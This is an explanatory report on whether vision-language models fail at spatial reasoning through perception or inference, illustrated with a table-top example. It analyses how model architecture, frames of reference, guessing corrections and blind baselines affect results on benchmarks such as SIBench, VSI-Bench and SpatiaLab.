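# Where vision-language models fail at spatial reasoning: perception or inference

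## How a vision-language model answers a spatial question

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video along with text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all accept images. Spatial reasoning means working out where things are relative to each other, how far apart they are, how a room looks from another chair, or what happens when something moves. In *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined nearly 20 public datasets into one test, SIBench, with three levels of task: basic perception, spatial understanding and planning. They found that models coped with the perception tasks but did consistently worse on the other two levels.

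That result could mean that the models perceive images well enough but reason badly about them. Other explanations are possible, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model gets from a photograph to an answer.

### From photograph to answer

Suppose a photograph shows a table. A thick book lies flat in the middle with a pencil on top. A cup stands behind the book and a little to its left, so a corner of the book covers part of it. A bowl stands to the right of the book. An empty chair faces the camera from the far side of the table. The image is 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high, and the question is whether the cup is left of the book.

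Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, a connector converts those lists into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model processes them together with the question. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL models, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), have these three parts. The smallest version cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, according to a comparison of architectures in *ReLoop-UME* (2026). The table photograph therefore becomes 64 columns and 48 rows, or 3,072 patches. For each patch, the encoder, SigLIP-2, computes a list of numbers that reflects the patch and its surroundings. The connector, a small two-layer network, then merges every two-by-two block of patches into a single "visual token", a list of 2,048 numbers, which leaves 768 tokens for the whole picture. If the cup is 80 pixels wide,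 it spans five patches but only two and a half tokens.

Yu and colleagues write the last step as A = f(concat(F′, E)), where F′ is the connector's output, E is the question in numerical form, f is the language model and A is the answer. In this basic design, all the language model's information about the photograph comes from F′. Qwen3-VL adds a second route, which sends features from three intermediate levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model. Each visual token also carries a position code. In Qwen3-VL, this code has axes for time, height in the image and width in the image, but none for distance from the camera. Any information that the cup is farther away than the book therefore has to come from the contents of the tokens.

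The language model then passes the sequence through a stack of layers. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced how models answer questions of this kind by swapping internal numbers between a picture and its mirror image. Swapping the visual tokens changed the model's left-or-right judgement in early layers but lost its effect in later ones, where swapping the text tokens mattered more and more. Swapping only the tokens that name the objects changed the judgement in a narrow band of middle layers. They interpret this to mean that the model attaches a location to a word such as "cup" around the middle layers and does the rest of its processing on the words.

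Finally, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, outputs one (such as "yes"), appends it to the sequence and runs again. In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, and each step becomes input for the next. Some models are trained to do this (Qwen3-VL comes in "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions), and others do it when prompted. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, 2026) compares prompts ranging from "Let's think step by step" to "Answer with only the letter". A chain of thought lets the model do more computation before it answers but doesn't give it a new view of the table.

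A few recent models drop the separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B turns each square of 48 by 48 pixels into a list of numbers with a single linear step and leaves everything else to the language model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found that the first 12 of the model's 48 layers still behave like an encoder, since the numbers representing the image hardly change in those layers when the accompanying text changes. So it still makes sense to ask what the encoder lost in such a model, although the boundary between encoder and language model now falls between layers of one network.

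### What one image leaves out

A camera flattens the scene, so different scenes can produce the same image. In the standard pinhole model, a point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of the lens appears f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a cup 8 cm wide at 1 m covers 80 pixels. A cup 16 cm wide at 2 m also covers 80 pixels, as does the 8 cm cup at 2 m if the lens has f = 2,000. *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026), which presents a depth estimator for robots, gives the general rule that multiplying the focal length and every depth by the same factor leaves each point on the same pixel. That system avoids the problem because the focal length of the robot's camera is known. A VLM that receives a stranger's photograph usually does not have the focal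 length.

A single photograph preserves some depth information. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) distinguishes metric depth, in real units, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift. If D is a valid relative depth map, so is αD + β for any positive α. This change preserves the order of objects, so a model can soundly conclude from one picture that the book is nearer than the cup, but not that it is 20 cm nearer unless something fixes the scale. Modern depth networks fix the scale statistically, using cues learned from very large collections of images, presumably including the usual size of a cup. The photograph contains no information about the back of the cup or the part hidden behind the book.

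### Five questions about the table

Answering "Is there a cup?" requires recognition and hardly any geometry. To answer "Is the cup partly hidden?", the model has to register that the cup continues behind the book even though its outline stops at the book's edge. "Is the cup left of the book?" requires comparing two positions, but both are in plain view.

The fourth question is what lies to the left of the book for someone sitting in the chair opposite. The answer is the bowl, which the photograph shows on the right. To find it, the model has to place a viewer in the chair, rotate the layout 180 degrees and work out again which object is on the left. The fifth question is what moves if someone pulls the book away. The pencil moves with the book, while the cup stays where it is and comes fully into view. The photograph doesn't show this outcome, which depends on the book supporting the pencil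 and being in front of the cup.

In this report, spatial perception means reporting a property or relation visible in the image. Spatial inference means working out a spatial fact that is not visible, by combining views, changing viewpoint, predicting a change or calculating. The first three questions require perception, and the last two require inference.

A sixth question, how wide the cup is or how far it is from the camera, is harder to classify as perception or inference. The cup is visible, but by the pinhole formula the picture alone doesn't determine its width. One way to get the answer is to assume a typical size or lens and calculate, which seems like inference. But a trained depth network produces the number in one pass with no visible calculation, and that seems more like perception.

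Published classifications disagree about what counts as perception. Yu and colleagues classify tasks by the number of objects involved, so an object's size falls under basic perception and the distance between two objects under spatial understanding, although the same missing scale affects both. *Lost in Perception* (2026), a study of physics and geometry diagrams, counts recognising what a diagram depicts, including its spatial configuration, as perception, and combining those elements into an answer as reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) counts scale, geometry and facing direction as perception, on the grounds that they are present in the visual signal.

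Whether a study counts judging size and distance as perception or inference changes its headline results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* attributes 53% of model failures to perception, 41% to inference about hidden facts and 5% to abstract reasoning. But errors of size and fit make up 62% of failures on its questions about what an object can be used for, and 56% on its questions about what is within reach. If judging size from a photograph counts as inference, most failures in those two groups would be reclassified from perception to inference. A claim that VLMs "fail at perception" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its author classified errors of size and distance.

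### Whose left?

The fourth question also brings in the frame of reference, the viewpoint from which directions are stated. If a basket were on the floor beside the chair, it could be left of the chair in the camera's frame but right of it in the chair's own frame, because the chair faces the camera. In the room's frame, the basket might be on the window side or to the north. This doesn't depend on where the photographer stands, but it often can't be determined from the photograph. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the linguists' names for the three frames: relative (a viewer's), intrinsic (the object's) and absolute (fixed bearings). The viewer can also be someone sitting in the chair, and in that person's relative frame the cup is right of the book.

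English speakers who name no frame of reference usually mean the camera's. Other languages can set up the axes of that frame differently, and Lee and colleagues summarise the conventions. English speakers treat the book as if it faced them, so the cup beyond it is "behind" the book, but they keep their own left and right. Hausa speakers apply their own forward direction to the book, so the same cup is "in front of" it. Tamil speakers rotate the whole frame, which reverses left and right as well as front and back.

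In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the instruction "Find the plant right of the sofa" for a sofa that faces the observer, and treat it as a failure when a VLM defaults to the observer's right instead of the sofa's. According to Lee and colleagues, that default is ordinary English usage. The model may well be unable to take the sofa's perspective, but its response to this instruction alone does not show that.

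Questions that name the viewpoint are a fairer test, and models do struggle with them. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) reports that taking the image away from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its performance by 14.8% on tasks from the camera's viewpoint and raised it by 1.1% on tasks from other viewpoints. The paper suggests that strong visual cues, such as an object appearing on the left of the picture, interfere with the shift to another viewpoint. The model may instead have been close to guessing on tasks from other viewpoints with or without the picture, which would explain a change as small as 1.1% equally well. This report avoids the usual labels "egocentric" and "allocentric" because Yu and colleagues found that some papers call the camera's viewpoint egocentric and others call it allocentric.

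### Four explanations for a wrong answer

If a model gets the first three questions right and the fourth wrong, sorting the questions by type will not explain why. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) proposes sorting errors by what fixes them. The method is to strengthen the visual information without changing the reasoning, then strengthen the reasoning without changing the visual information, and count how many errors each change fixes. There are four competing explanations of what such fixes would reveal.

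According to the extraction explanation, the model never recovers the needed geometry from the image. The vision encoder is usually blamed. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching pictures to captions, keep the general meaning of an image but discard local geometry and fine spatial structure. This seems plausible because "a cup and a book on a table" is a good caption for thousands of arrangements, so caption matching does little to train an encoder to preserve the distance between the cup and the book. Encoders trained with other objectives, such as reconstructing masked parts of an image, may preserve more spatial detail.

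According to the access explanation, the model encodes the geometry but doesn't use it in its answer. This failure could occur in the middle layers, where, by Kang and colleagues' account, the cup's location has to pass from the visual tokens to the word "cup" before the model can use it. If the transfer fails, the model answers without using the cup's position, even though the visual tokens still contain it.

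Under the computation explanation, the model has the geometry but cannot carry out the required transformation or calculation. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which tests VLMs on predicting changed scenes, describes cases where models located the relevant objects correctly but failed to work out the effects of the change. On removal questions, they treated the removed object as the only thing blocking the view. If a book and a vase both stood in front of a cup, a model with this fault would report that removing the book leaves the cup completely uncovered.

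Failures of access and computation are hard to tell apart. If a model holds the positions of a cup, a bowl and a chair but never rotates them, one could say either that it did not use the positions, which is a failure of access, or that it cannot rotate them, which is a failure of computation. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of language models on nine kinds of structured data, similarly distinguishes preserving structural information from computing with it. It finds that accuracy alone cannot show which of the two a model has managed.

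Finally, the measurement explanation is that the split between perception and inference may come from the tests. Guessing would score 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions, 25% on questions with four options and close to zero when the model must produce a number. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would therefore score 75%, 62.5% and about 50% on the three formats. If the perception questions are yes-or-no and the distance questions require a number, this model scores about 25 percentage points higher on perception, even though it knows half the answers in both. The position of the correct answer can distort scores even more. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, a benchmark of computer-generated block objects, and includes as a control a five-option question whose correct answer is always the middle one. With the images removed,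 Gemma4-31B scored 100% on this question by choosing the middle option every time.

Researchers have three main ways to test these explanations. They can give the VLM a correct description of the scene in words or numbers. They can train a small model, called a probe, to predict a chosen fact, such as the cup's position, from the VLM's internal numbers. Or they can train the VLM further and see what improves.

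| Explanation | Given a correct description | When researchers probe the internals | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Accuracy rises sharply | The probe fails, starting at the encoder's output | Training the language model alone helps little; changing the encoder helps |
| Access | Accuracy rises sharply | The probe succeeds on images where the VLM answers wrongly | Training the language model alone helps a lot |
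| Computation | Accuracy stays low on questions that need a transformation | The probe finds the original positions and fails to find the transformed ones | Practice on the transformation helps, even when the practice is in text |
| Measurement | The gap between task types depends on answer format more than on the description | The probe does equally well on the facts behind "easy" and "hard" questions | Gains vanish when the format changes, or persist when the image is gone |

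Extraction and access failures both predict that a model will improve when given a text description of the image. If it does improve, computation was probably not the problem, but the result doesn't show whether the geometry was never extracted or was extracted but not accessible to the language model. Distinguishing the two requires a probe of the encoder's output, or training that leaves the encoder unchanged.

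None of the three tests separates perception from inference as cleanly as it appears to in the table. A description can leave the model less to work out. *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning* (2026) supplies lists that give each object's name, the position of its centre and its size. If such a list puts the cup 12 cm to the left of the book and 20 cm beyond it, the model can find the distance between their centres by simple arithmetic: √(12² + 20²), or about 23 cm. A description that says "from the chair, the bowl is on the left" would state the answer itself. So the more of the problem a description solves, the weaker the evidence a large gain provides.

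A probe may fail because it had too few training examples, and even a successful probe shows only that a fact is present, which the VLM may still ignore. Wang and Xu therefore shift the internal numbers for an object from the pattern typical of one quarter of the image towards the pattern typical of another, and check whether the answer changes to match. In ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, this had almost no effect in the shallow layers, even though the pattern was already available there. It affected the answers only in the middle or later layers.

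The conclusion researchers can draw from training depends on which part of the model they train. If they freeze the encoder and connector, train only the language model, and accuracy rises sharply on new images, the language model must have been receiving the information it needed, unless it has learned some regularity of the training set that lets it answer without the image. Testing the trained model without images is a quick way to check for this.

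The four explanations can also be true at the same time, or different ones can apply to different models. Kang and colleagues examined two older VLMs that made many left-or-right errors. They found signs that the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B detected objects poorly, while the errors of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B seemed to arise after the encoder, where information about locations should pass to the words. They call these diagnoses preliminary.

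## What broad benchmarks show, task by task

The view that vision-language models see well but reason badly comes largely from broad benchmarks, which test the same models on many kinds of spatial question and compare average scores. These averages can't separate the extraction, access and computation explanations, but they can test the measurement explanation by showing whether scores are lower on questions about what the model has to work out than on questions about what is visible.

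### SIBench and its three levels

Yu and colleagues make the most explicit case for a split. They released SIBench in September 2025, with about 8,800 questions about single images, sets of views and videos. They preferred human annotation to model-generated answers where both existed. The benchmark's 23 tasks fall into three levels. Basic perception covers whether one object or class of objects is present, whether something hides it, how many there are, and what shape it has. Spatial understanding covers relations between objects, including motion and imagined viewpoints. Planning has only two tasks, finding the way out of a maze on a grid and filling in the missing turns on a route through rooms.

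For multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, an answer is simply right or wrong. For questions that need a number, Yu and colleagues use mean relative accuracy (MRA), a rule from an earlier benchmark called VSI-Bench:

MRA = (1/10) · Σ 1(|ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ), for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the model's answer, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of ten tests that the answer passes. The loosest test requires an error below 50%, and the strictest requires one below 5%. If an object is 5 m away, an answer of 5.6 m is off by 12%, so it passes eight tests and scores 0.8. In one of the failures that Yu and colleagues show, GPT-5 answered 2.6 m for a spray bottle 5.5 m from the camera. That answer is off by 53% and scores zero, the same as an answer of 100 m would.

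Yu and colleagues conclude that current models are "observers rather than reasoners". They credit the models with high proficiency at detecting objects, understanding occlusion and judging simple spatial relations. They list four weaknesses: estimating quantities, combining views, following change over time, and spatial imagination, which they describe as almost entirely absent. These are the scores for ten of the 23 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

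| Task | Level | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Perception | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | Perception | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Counting | Perception | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Object shape | Perception | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Spatial relation | Understanding | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Spatial grid | Understanding | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
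| Multi-view reasoning | Understanding | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Spatial imagination | Understanding | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Maze navigation | Planning | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Route planning | Planning | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The claim of competent perception fits only the existence task well. All four models score at least 0.90 on it, and no other perception task comes close to that for every model. The existence scores are all multiples of one fortieth, which suggests a set of only 40 questions, so the differences between models there mean little. Occlusion scores range only from 0.56 to 0.73. If most of those questions offer two answers, as many perception questions seem to, then Qwen2.5-VL-72B did barely better than chance. Shape scores are lower still, although some shape questions in the source datasets require the model to combine several views, and it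 isn't obvious that those belong under perception.

Yu and colleagues count spatial relations among the things that models perceive well, but their table puts the task on the understanding level. Under this report's definition, judging a visible relation is perception. Moving the task to the perception level would raise the perception average, lower the understanding average and widen the gap between them, so the way they classify tasks doesn't always favour their conclusion.

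Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.86 on mazes and 0.39 on routes. Both planning tasks require a sequence of moves, and a maze may well need more of them. But a maze is a flat grid in which colours mark the walls, start and exit, while a route question requires the model to build a layout of several rooms from a video. The same model's score of 0.9975 on spatial grids also fits this pattern. So a model can chain steps together when the layout is easy to extract, which counts against a general failure of spatial inference.

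Mental rotation doesn't fit this pattern as well. One of the spatial imagination questions shows a solid made of cubes and asks which option is the same solid rotated. GPT-5 chose wrongly, even though the picture is as clean as a maze. Three of the four models scored between 0.27 and 0.29 on the task as a whole, about what guessing would earn with four options. GPT-5's 0.46 is low but well above that, so "near-total absence" describes the other three models better than GPT-5.

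### Taking out the guesses

Random choice also scores higher on SIBench's perception questions (0.42) than on its understanding (0.28) or planning (0.25) questions, according to Yu and colleagues' table. Some of the apparent advantage of perception must therefore come from having more questions with few options.

There is a standard correction. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k) · chance, and solving for k gives

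k = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for guessing, a pure guesser scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. GPT-5's corrected score on perception is (0.6934 − 0.4182) / (1 − 0.4182), or about 0.47. The table below applies the same correction to five models. The first number in each cell is the published average. The second is the corrected score, which is calculated from the published table and which Yu and colleagues don't report.

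| Model | Perception | Understanding | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.69 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.63 → 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 → 0.39 | 0.56 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| InternVL-3-78B | 0.61 → 0.34 | 0.53 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.58 → 0.28 | 0.54 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 → 0.23 | 0.40 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.07 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer score higher on perception than on understanding, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores higher on understanding. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, still has a gap, scoring 0.23 on perception, 0.16 on understanding and 0.07 on planning. The two open-weight models also stay clearly behind on planning. On these figures, some models show the split, but the strongest general-purpose models in the table don't, so it isn't a general property of VLMs.

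The correction is rough. It assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know an answer, whereas real models favour certain options and can often rule out one or two. SIBench also mixes formats within a level. Numerical answers have no obvious chance score, and mean relative accuracy gives partial credit to a model that guesses a typical size. Correcting a level's average score can also give a different result from correcting each format separately and then averaging. Suppose half of a level is yes-or-no questions, on which a model scores 0.9, and half is four-option questions, on which it scores 0.3. Correcting the two halves separately gives 0.80 and 0.07, which average 0.43. Correcting the combined score of 0.6 against the combined chance of 0.375 gives 0.36. An error of that size could create or hide a modest gap, so the safest reading is that SIBench's level averages don't establish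 a gap for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The planning averages are mostly maze scores. The published numbers add up only if the level has 400 mazes and, for most of the models, 59 route questions. GPT-5's average adds up only with 194 route questions. With the same mix as the others, GPT-5 would average about 0.72 on planning instead of 0.63. The best models do well on mazes and badly on route questions, so the average depends on the proportions of the two. The ranking is also unstable. On a reduced version of SIBench with 40 questions per task, GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on planning by 0.78 to 0.68, but on the full version it lost by 0.63 to 0.80.

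### Rooms on video

SIBench took some of its route questions, and its scoring rule, from VSI-Bench. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built VSI-Bench from 288 videos of real interiors, including homes, offices and factories. The videos come from datasets that also contain 3D scans, which let the team generate most of the answers from true positions and sizes. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions in eight tasks. Four concern layout: counting objects, saying which of several objects is nearest to another, giving directions from a named position, and planning a route. Three ask for a measurement (of an object, a distance or a room), and one asks in what order things appeared. A typical direction question places someone by the sofa, facing the suitcase, and asks whether the microwave is to the front-left, front-right, back-left or back-right. The camera may never have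 been there, so the model has to combine frames and then work out directions from a new viewpoint.

On a subset of 400 questions, people averaged 79%, 33 percentage points above the best model at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro. People scored between 94% and 100% on the layout and order tasks. The gap was much narrower on the three measurement tasks, and Yang and colleagues suggest that models may be relatively strong at estimating quantities. Yu and colleagues used the same scoring rule but list estimating quantities among the models' main weaknesses, even though GPT-5 scored 0.76 on object size in SIBench and only 0.65 on occlusion.

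Prior knowledge may explain part of this disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that models scored well above chance on object size even without the video, presumably because they know roughly how long a sofa is. They can't use such knowledge to guess the distance between a particular sofa and a particular suitcase. A high score on size is therefore weak evidence that a model can measure things in a picture.

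*Thinking in Space* is also an early source for the claim that reasoning is the bottleneck. Yang and colleagues examined 163 wrong answers by Gemini 1.5 Pro. These were every multiple-choice error in the 400-question subset and the worse half of the numerical answers. After each answer, they prompted the model to explain it step by step, and human examiners used the explanations to assign each error to one or more of four types. Visual perception errors involved failing to recognise an object or misclassifying it. Linguistic errors involved faulty logic, arithmetic or reading. Relational reasoning errors were mistakes about distance, direction or size, and transformation errors involved getting the overall layout wrong or failing to take another perspective. The last two types, which the paper groups as spatial reasoning, accounted for about 71% of the errors.

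The 71% figure is weak evidence, mainly because the error categories limit perception to recognition. If the vision encoder lost all information about depth and the model therefore placed a chair 2 m too far away, the examiners would see a correctly named chair at the wrong distance and classify the error as relational reasoning. The 71% therefore includes an unknown number of extraction failures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which counts scale and facing direction as perception, would classify many of the same errors as perception errors.

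The explanations are a second weak point. The model wrote each one after giving its answer, so the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. A model that guessed "left" can still write a fluent account of turning towards the window. Examiners who read that account would find a specific reasoning error, even though the answer might not have involved any reasoning. The method does reliably show that Gemini 1.5 Pro usually identified the objects correctly.

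Scores on VSI-Bench have risen a lot since 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.4 on the full benchmark. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) describes a model with a language backbone of only 4 billion parameters that scores 73.0 after extensive training on spatial data and 63.3 with a smaller training set. Another specialised model, GeoThinker-8B, scores 72.6. General-purpose models without such training have done less well from video alone. On five of the tasks, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.2, compared with 95.2 when Du, Ropero and colleagues gave it tools that computed answers from true 3D data (*GraFT*, 2026).

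Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a different kind of test, gives some idea of how far models from late 2026 have advanced since o3. An AI agent looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan, repeating the task for 50 apartments. The score measures how well the rooms and their connections match the real plan, with 0 for a random drawing and 1 for a perfect one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, level with the human baseline, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is fourth among the models. The task requires spatial inference because no single photograph shows the whole plan. This result is not the same as matching people on VSI-Bench, since the agents can keep notes from one apartment to the next and 0.586 is far from perfect for both people and machines. But it does mean that the 33-point gap of 2024 is a poor guide to what the newest systems can do.

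### Choosing an answer and writing one

SIBench's levels are hard to compare because it mixes formats. *SpatiaLab* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by giving models the same 1,400 questions twice, once with four answer options and once without options. The questions cover relative position, depth and occlusion, orientation, size and scale, navigation, and 3D geometry. The images are cluttered photographs of real places, with an average of 21 objects each, more than half of them only partly visible.

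With answer options, the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.93%, compared with 87.57% for people. Without options, the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.93%, compared with 64.93% for people. Wasi and colleagues report that models lose roughly 10 to 25 percentage points when the options are removed, and they interpret the format with options as a test of recognition and the one without as a test of generation.

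Guessing could account for all of GPT-5-mini's drop in score when the answer options are removed. It scored 54.29% with four options, which becomes 39% after correcting for a chance level of 25%. That is slightly below the 40.93% it scored when it had to write its own answers. The same correction lowers the human score from 87.57% to 83%, still far above the 64.93% people scored without options. The options may have helped people in another way, such as by showing what sort of answer was expected, or the open answers may have been marked strictly. People's lead over the best model shrinks from 33 points to 24 without the options, so the measured gap depends noticeably on the format.

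Since every question in the multiple-choice version has four options, its categories are easier to compare than SIBench's levels:

| Category | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 62.7% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| Orientation | 60.4% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| Navigation | 56.5% | 52.3% | 49.8% |
| Depth and occlusion | 54.8% | 50.2% | 39.0% |
| 3D geometry | 48.7% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
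| Size and scale | 44.8% | 43.7% | 49.6% |

None of these three models scores higher on depth and occlusion than on navigation, although they should if perception were easy and inference hard. Depth and occlusion is GPT-4o-mini's weakest category. But the categories mix perception and inference. Some occlusion questions ask what is behind an object, which requires inference, and some navigation questions may require little more than seeing where the door is. The two stronger models score highest on relative position, which agrees with SIBench's fairly high scores for spatial relations. Both score lowest on size and scale, which is also the hardest category to classify as perception or inference.

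### Static and dynamic puzzles

Another way to look for the split between perception and inference is to compare questions about a fixed scene with questions that require the model to imagine a change. *Spatial-DISE* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with 559 multiple-choice puzzles, many of them modelled on the paper tests psychologists use to measure spatial ability. Static puzzles leave everything in place, while dynamic ones require mentally rotating, folding or assembling something. The puzzles are also divided into intrinsic ones, which concern the parts of one object, and extrinsic ones, which concern how objects relate to each other or to an outside viewpoint. Examples include finding the missing face of a cube (intrinsic, static), predicting how a punched sheet of paper looks unfolded (intrinsic, dynamic), working out the side view of a solid (extrinsic, static) and fitting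 separate pieces together (extrinsic, dynamic).

Across 32 models the average was 28.4%, against 76.8% for a group of 54 people and about 25% for guessing. The scores for each type of puzzle are as follows:

| | Intrinsic, static | Extrinsic, static | Intrinsic, dynamic | Extrinsic, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 81.1% | 80.2% | 61.1% |
| Proprietary models, average | 27.7% | 28.9% | 35.2% | 26.0% |
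| Open-weight models, average | 19.3% | 25.1% | 29.1% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 25.7% | 33.6% | 23.8% |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking | 35.6% | 31.4% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Guessing | 24.7% | 26.3% | 24.3% | 25.4% |

Models did no better on static puzzles than on dynamic ones. If anything, they did best on dynamic puzzles about a single object. Huang and colleagues find this counter-intuitive and suggest that models pick up fragments of strategy for handling change without first building a sound picture of the static scene. Both kinds of puzzle may simply be too hard, since most of the scores are so close to guessing that there is hardly any ability to compare. The "static" puzzles also don't test perception in the sense used here, because the missing face of a cube has to be inferred and a side view drawn from another angle requires a change of viewpoint. SpaceCast-Bench, with its questions about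 changed scenes, is closer to everyday prediction than folding puzzles are.

The exception is Doubao-1.5-thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, which scored 61.9% on assembly puzzles, level with people. Huang and colleagues observed that it compared edges, angles and connection points one by one instead of trying to picture the assembled shape. The 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 73%, so the match with people is approximate, but the score is well above chance. At least some dynamic puzzles can be solved by comparing visible features step by step. But the same model scored only 30.8% on paper-folding puzzles, which involve a fold, a punch and an unfold. The average for all models was 25.4%.

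Huang and colleagues also sorted a sample of errors, and their result was very similar to that of Yang and colleagues. Of 200 wrong answers from four models, they classed 72.5% as reasoning errors, 17.5% as perceptual errors and 10% as failures to understand the question. Here another model, Doubao-1.6-thinking, proposed each label with an explanation, and a human checked both. Huang and colleagues warn that the proposed label may have biased the checker and that the figures show only a trend. A quarter of the sample also came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 22.9% overall, slightly below the guessing rate. When a model does no better than guessing, it isn't clear that its wrong answers result from faulty perception or faulty reasoning.

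Huang and colleagues also tried to rule out perception directly. The usual layout merges the question and all its options into one image, which might confuse a model, so they gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B each picture separately. Accuracy was 26.1% with the merged image and 24.9% with separate ones. They conclude that perceiving the layout is not the main difficulty, but both results are at chance. A model that can't solve the puzzles for another reason, such as failing to extract the shapes, wouldn't improve with a tidier layout either. The experiment would be more informative with a model that solves half the puzzles.

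### Taking the image away

All these comparisons assume that a model's score reflects how it uses the picture. The simplest check is to remove the picture and ask again. A model can still score well, as Gemma4-31B did when it answered the BedBench control question perfectly with no images.

In *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes*, Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) ran this check on Ego3D-Bench, which has more than 8,600 questions about street scenes, each photographed by five to seven cameras on a car. They had left out questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, such as the size of a familiar object. On the multiple-choice questions, where chance was 37.5%, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro together averaged 58.8% with the images and 53.8% without them. The two models therefore scored about 16 percentage points above chance from the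 text alone, and adding the images raised their average by only 5 more.

The wording of the questions probably explains a good part of the blind score. The templates name the camera in which each object appears, for example a pedestrian in the front view. One group of questions asks whether the car would get closer to an object if it moved in a given direction. A model that reads "front view" can work out without the images that driving forward brings the pedestrian nearer. With images, GPT-4o scored 86.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 88.4% on this group, compared with 35.8% and 37.7% on estimating travel time, which depends on an actual distance. If the models did answer from the wording, the blind score weakens Ego3D-Bench as a test of vision, but it is also mild evidence that the models can reason correctly about space from a verbal description.

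VSI-Bench at first seemed safe from this problem. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 34.0% with video and 14.5% without it (blind). Averaged over six strong models, blind scores were generally below a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each task. But blind models did well on object size, and the small open-weight LongVILA-8B scored 47.5% on counting, partly because it often answered "2". Yang and colleagues also found that models struggled to beat the baseline on absolute distance, relative direction and route planning, even with the video. The low scores on those tasks show that the models failed but give almost no information about how.

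A blind test shows only what a model can answer without training on the benchmark's questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, tested what a model could learn to answer without visual input. They split VSI-Bench's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. Its average score rose from 24.7 to 42.7, only a few points below what Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored with the videos (the scoring differs slightly for the multiple-choice questions). The same procedure added only 5.4 points on MMStar, whose designers had selected questions that need the image.

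The regularities behind this are simple. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Dishwashers are all about the same size, so a model that has learned the average for each kind of object can answer many size questions well. Room sizes cluster around a typical value. The rise was larger for numerical questions (21.9 points) than for multiple choice (13.6), which makes high scores on size and counting especially hard to interpret and adds to the doubt about whether models are "relatively strong" at measurement. The shortcuts don't seem to come mainly from prior knowledge. When Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of the LLaVA-OneVision model, a larger language model did not raise the blind score on VSI-Bench, although it did on MMMU, a test of academic subjects.

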